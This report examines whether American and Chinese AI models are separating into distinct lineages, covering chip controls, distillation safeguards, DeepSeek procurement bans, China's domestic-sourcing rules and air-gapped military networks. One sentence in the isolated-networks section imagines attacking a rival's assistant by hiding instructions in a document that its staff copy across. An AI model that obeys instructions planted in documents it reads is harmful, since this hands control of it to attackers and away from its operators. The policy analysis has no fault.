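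Training is much harder to move to different chips. Thousands of chips have to exchange updates continually for weeks, and a fault in the chips, the connections or the software can stop the whole run. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend to run the model. Huawei, however, says it trained its Pangu models entirely on its own chips.

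A chip shortage therefore affects lineage mainly by reducing the number of companies that can pretrain a base model. The others have to build on existing weights, which increases overlap with the United States only if those weights are American. In late November, with GLM-5.5 delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on its own existing model with 750 billion weights. A smaller Chinese company with no base model could use an American one, but it would more likely choose Qwen or DeepSeek, as PLA buyers have.

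### Who can use whose models

American limits on Chinese users apply mainly to the third route, training on outputs. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its developer service in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate.

China restricts foreign services too. Companies offering AI to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can block foreign services that do not comply. Apple turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones in China, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025. China has also blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Alibaba's ModelScope site and several mirrors carry copies of the same weights, including those of American models.

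If Anthropic's allegations against Alibaba are right, the limits on Claude had clear gaps. They may be working better now. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes American companies and the government clamping down together on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

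The GLM-5.5 delay is the most specific evidence so far that access limits can slow a Chinese model, though the report of it comes from one anonymous person. Better safeguards could delay the model only if Z.AI had been relying on American models' answers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in September. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Safeguards cannot recover answers that developers have already saved. They also don't affect the many collections of GPT answers that researchers have published as free datasets, which a Chinese developer can download without an OpenAI account.

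Export law does even less to keep model weights separate. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the framework set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The November 2026 rule that tightened the chip controls also formally removed the category for model weights. Developers protect closed weights by keeping them secret, and no American export rule has stopped Chinese users from downloading open ones.

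### American and allied bans

Procurement rules are the only barrier aimed directly at a rival's models, but the early ones mostly covered DeepSeek's app. Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025) gave state employees and contractors until 12 February 2025 to delete the DeepSeek application and "any other application developed by DeepSeek" from government devices. A Senate bill listed in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* would cover applications and services from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or companies it owns. Neither text clearly covers an employee who uses the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model through an American company's service, as Pentagon staff could with Ask Sage.

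Some lawmakers wanted broader bans from the start. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that bills in Georgia and Kansas would have kept other Chinese models, as well as DeepSeek, off state devices. But the US Navy's January 2025 warning about DeepSeek, one of the best-known early "bans", was not really about China. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the warning reflected an existing restriction on public AI tools that also covered ChatGPT.

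The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in an order dated 24 July 2026 but not made public until October. The order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's own products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems*, 2026). Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period started on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, about four weeks before the public learned of the order.

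The order does not define how much DeepSeek ancestry brings a product under the ban. Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, which starts from R1's weights, is almost certainly covered. R1-Distill-Llama-70B should be too, since DeepSeek made it, although Meta pretrained its weights. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models are harder to classify because they were trained on R1's answers but contain none of DeepSeek's weights. The order does not mention Qwen or Kimi, so an agency could replace a DeepSeek tool with one built on Kimi.

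Many of the stated reasons for banning DeepSeek concern its online service. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, lists the flow of data to servers in China, possible malware and the general risk to federal systems. Running the weights on an American server addresses the data flow but not the other two concerns. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, quotes China's foreign ministry as objecting to "overstretching of the concept of national security".

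The DHS order exempts national security systems because DHS has no authority over them. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence each issue orders for their own part of the government. Legislation from December 2025 partly fills this gap. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, mentions a ban on DeepSeek in national security systems used for intelligence. The 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law on military policy, ordered the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer and barred contractors from using it on Pentagon work. The act's definition of prohibited AI can also extend to other developers from China and three other rival states.

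The table compares how far these texts reach.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | DeepSeek weights on an American server | Qwen or Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's order | Issued February 2025 | Unclear | Not covered |
| Senate bill on DeepSeek | Proposed | Unclear | Not covered |
| 2026 defence authorisation act | Law | Covered | Possibly covered |
| DHS order | In force for civilian agencies | Covered | Not covered |
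| No Adversarial AI Act | Proposed | Covered | Covered once on the list |

The No Adversarial AI Act is the broadest of these measures. The version introduced in 2025 would have a federal council keep a public list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would bar agencies from buying or using anything on it without an exception, for instance for research. It had not passed when the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) quoted one of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, in October. A list would settle Qwen's status quickly, but the council would still have to decide whether an American product containing Qwen's weights counts as Qwen.

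The 2027 defence authorisation bill, which Congress had not finished by early December, could change the Pentagon's rules again. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version passed by the House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

Allied bans vary in the same way. In February 2025 Australia ordered DeepSeek's products, apps and web services off government systems, and South Korea's defence ministry blocked the service on internet-connected computers. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning that July explicitly exempted DeepSeek's open models if users ran them locally, without contacting the company's servers. A Czech office that followed this advice would keep its data away from China, but its assistant would start from the same weights as one used by a PLA unit running the same model.

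### China's domestic-sourcing rules

China's main policy for replacing foreign technology in government, called *xinchuang* (short for "information technology application innovation"), began with office equipment. Procurement standards from December 2023 steer government buyers towards processors and operating systems that have passed a Chinese security assessment, and the first list of approved processors included none from the American companies Intel or AMD. A separate instruction, Document 79, reportedly requires state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027.

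Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had since told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects in the early stages of construction. American limits on what Nvidia may sell and Chinese limits on what state projects may install both put pressure on Chinese buyers.

Under Xinchuang, procurement depends mainly on who makes a product and whether it has passed an assessment. These criteria work fairly well for a processor, which has a factory and a part number, but less well for a model. A procurement officer would see a server with Ascend chips and a DeepSeek model as thoroughly Chinese, even if the model were R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which Meta pretrained. American rules have the opposite problem with Composer 2, an American product that contains Chinese weights.

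Classified work has stricter rules. Contractors need secrecy clearance, and China's revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, forbids connecting classified systems to the internet or other public networks without the required protection. These rules make it very hard for a classified office to use ChatGPT or Claude directly, but they don't require anyone to trace the origins of a model that a cleared contractor installs.

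Chinese military buyers also do not always follow the official preference for domestic chips. The PLA laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B" in May 2025 wanted to run it on sixteen Nvidia H100s rather than domestic Ascend chips, even though the United States had restricted H100 sales to China more than two years earlier.

### What isolated networks stop

Classified military networks have no ordinary connection to the internet. An officer using one cannot query a foreign company's chatbot, and the company cannot see the officer's files, change a model running on the network or switch it off.

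Model weights can still enter an isolated network, because its owners need some way to bring in software. Staff typically download the files on a separate computer, check that nobody has altered them, scan them for malicious code, and transfer them on a drive or through a one-way link. At 500 megabytes a second, a portable drive would copy R1's 671 gigabytes in about 22 minutes.

None of those checks would normally reveal a model's ancestry. A virus scanner looks for harmful programs, and weights are a large table of numbers. The officer in charge could run the weight test described earlier at the same point, but only if the officer thought to do it.

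Saved answers can get past limits on access in the same way. PLA Unit 96941's code-summarising model was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, and the unit meant to run it on military networks with no access to GPT-3.5. Nobody could have collected new answers on those networks, but the trained model could still have run there.

Isolation makes related systems less alike over time. Suppose Norvia and Meridia install the same base model on closed networks. Norvia replaces it with a new release every six months, while Meridia keeps the original for three years and adds its own secret files. The two assistants will soon differ in their weights and their knowledge of recent events. If Norvia found a weakness in its copy of the old release, it would still have to get an attack onto Meridia's network, perhaps by hiding instructions in a document that Meridian staff would copy across.

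### Whether the two sides are separating

The argument that American and Chinese AI are separating into two lineages starts with how quickly models go out of date. ChatBIT's base model was obsolete within about two years. If armed forces keep replacing their models, the shared base models of 2023 and 2024 will drop out of use even without a ban, and only new cases of one side building on the other's models will matter.

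Several of the ways American and Chinese AI systems come to share origins are closing. PLA buyers have moved from Llama to Chinese models, while the Pentagon buys Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok and must remove DeepSeek. Distilling American models is getting harder, and Anysphere is considering giving up Chinese weights. The technology stack is also splitting, from chips to applications. If Chinese developers have to use Ascend chips, train without Claude's answers, and rely increasingly on text written by their own earlier models, each generation of their models should have less in common with its American counterpart.

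Those who expect continued mixing can reply that none of these barriers reliably stops people from copying open weights, which costs almost nothing and takes only one successful download. Influence can also pass through several models in turn. If Anthropic's allegations are right and Moonshot used Claude's answers to train Kimi K2.5, then Claude helped shape the model that became the base of Composer 2. Some of an American model's behavior would then have passed into a Chinese model and back into an American product, despite export controls, access bans and the rivalry between the companies.

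The dated evidence suggests that mixing continued up to the middle of 2026. Anysphere launched Composer 2 in March, more than three years after the first chip controls. The alleged Alibaba campaign ran from April to June, long after Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies. The case for separation rests more on events since July, such as the DHS order, the remote-computing rule and the delay to GLM-5.5. The remote-computing rule is too new to have had much effect on any finished model, and the reports of delays come from anonymous sources. These events don't yet prove that the links have broken, but they are the first good sign that access limits and chip controls are reinforcing each other.

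The two sides' hardware is divided much more clearly than their models. Different chips do not guarantee different models, since the same release of Qwen can run on either side's chips. The case for separate model lineages is strongest for general assistants that defence ministries choose themselves, because each side now usually picks its own country's models. It is weakest for commercial software, where a contractor may not know which models the product contains.

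A growing quality gap could do more than a ban to reduce commercial overlap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. A programmer who wants the best coding tool might then drop Kimi. Airbnb might keep using Qwen, which would still be cheap, because answering a guest's question about a refund doesn't require the newest model. The chip rule may also delay a model without keeping it out of the United States. If Z.AI finishes GLM-5.5 in 2027 and publishes the weights, American companies can download them the same day.
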